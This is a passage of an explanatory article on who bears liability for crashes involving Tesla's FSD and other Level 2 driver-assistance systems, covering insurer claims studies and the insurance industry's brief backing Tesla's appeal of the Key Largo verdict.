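Tesla does not accept liability for crashes under FSD (Supervised), and no other carmaker appears to have accepted it for a Level 2 system in the United States. In *Litigating Partial Autonomy*, Robertson (2024) wrote that the industry considers the driver fully responsible because the system needs constant supervision. Robertson thinks this is probably wrong in law, because carmakers have worked to win drivers' trust and drivers cannot always retake control in time. Robertson expects manufacturers to face primary liability, perhaps reduced for the driver's carelessness. The Key Largo jury, however, assigned the larger share of liability to the driver.

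Guidewire's *The Future of Auto Claims*, an article from an insurance software company, says that Volvo and Mercedes-Benz have publicly committed to accepting liability while their automated systems are active. These promises do not help a driver who must supervise the software.

Tesla does pay for some crashes under FSD as a car insurer. According to Carrier Management, its plan gives drivers who use FSD for more than half their miles a monthly discount of up to 10 percent. When one of these drivers causes a crash, the plan covers the driver's liability up to the policy limit. Paying the claim is not an admission that the car was defective. An insurer tied to the manufacturer also has little reason to seek recovery from it.

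### What the claims data show

The newest research from insurers concerns crash avoidance features, such as automatic emergency braking, which act only when a collision looks likely. Moore (2026), in *How crash avoidance tech simultaneously raises and slashes repair costs*, compared otherwise identical cars from the 2017 to 2022 model years with and without a bundle of these features:

| Cover | Number of claims | Cost per claim | Total cost |
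|---|---|---|---|
| Collision (the customer's own car) | About 10 percent lower | About 10 percent higher | About 5 percent lower |
| Property damage liability (vehicles the customer hits) | Almost 40 percent lower | 15 percent higher | Almost 30 percent lower |

Part of the higher cost per claim comes from replacing sensors. The rest is because the features prevent many cheap, low-speed collisions, so a higher proportion of the remaining crashes are serious.

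HLDI found in a December 2025 bulletin that Mazdas with bigger bundles of features generally had fewer claims. But adding Driver Attention Alert, which suggests a break when it detects tiredness or inattention, brought no further reduction. The alert works only between 41 and 86 mph, and it judges attention from the road camera and the car's movements, without watching the driver's face. The result is therefore weak evidence against the closer monitoring that the Key Largo plaintiffs wanted.

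None of these features steers continuously, so the studies do not show whether Level 2 systems reduce claims. The most recent insurer-funded finding on that question appears to be from a July 2024 review of evidence on Nissan and BMW cars by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), HLDI's sister organization. IIHS (2024) found that 2017–19 Nissan Rogues with collision warnings and emergency braking had 8 percent fewer property damage liability claims, and that adding ProPILOT Assist, Nissan's Level 2 system, brought no further benefit. BMW's Level 2 system also brought no statistically significant extra reduction.

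The lower crash rate of Rogues with ProPILOT Assist may not be due to the system. In police crash records, these cars had 62 percent fewer front-to-rear crashes than Rogues with no crash avoidance features, compared with 54 percent fewer for those with emergency braking and adaptive cruise control. But the advantage was just as large on slow roads, where drivers would seldom use ProPILOT Assist. Jessica Cicchino, the institute's senior vice president for research, found that Rogues with the system were also more likely to have good headlights, and that the differences in crash rates were greatest in the dark. The institute's president, David Harkey, compared partial automation to power windows or heated seats.

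The evidence has two large gaps. The claims data do not record whether the system was on when the car crashed, and the cars were between five and 11 years old at the time. A modern Tesla on FSD could do better. Lemonade, unlike HLDI, has a record of FSD miles, so it could test this by publishing claims per mile with FSD on and off for the same kinds of road. Until someone publishes that comparison, the 50 percent discount rests mainly on the manufacturer's figures.

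### Why insurers sided with Tesla

The American Property Casualty Insurance Association (APCIA) joined the brief asking the appeals court to overturn the Key Largo verdict, even though a finding that carmakers share the blame should help insurers recover what they pay out for drivers.

In the brief, published by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, APCIA and its co-signers explain that they want product liability law to be predictable and to encourage companies to develop safer products. They argue that the verdict and the $200 million in punitive damages do the opposite. The brief does not mention subrogation or how the verdict would affect car insurers.

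The other likely reasons can be inferred from the members' business. APCIA's members write nearly 63 percent of American property and casualty insurance and more than 67 percent of Florida's commercial insurance. They therefore insure many businesses that injured people might sue, and a rule that makes manufacturers easier to sue could cost them more in product liability claims than it saves on drivers' policies.

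The verdict is also little help to drivers' insurers. In a $129 million loss, a driver's insurer will pay its full limit whether the jury assigns the driver 67 or 100 percent of the blame. Florida generally makes each party pay only its own share, so the insurer would not have paid more than the driver's share and would have nothing to recover. In smaller crashes, assigning the manufacturer part of the blame could reduce what the driver's insurer owes, but proving the defect would usually cost more than the insurer would save.

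Insurers may also share the brief's fear that carmakers will abandon safety technology. That would be a good reason to defend emergency braking but a weaker one to defend Autopilot. The brief calls Autopilot a safety-enhancing technology, but insurer-funded researchers have found little evidence that such systems prevent crashes.

APCIA does not always side with carmakers. It and another insurers' association, the National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies, have raised concerns about a proposed federal law that would override state rules on self-driving vehicles, according to the Casualty Actuarial Society's *Developing News*.
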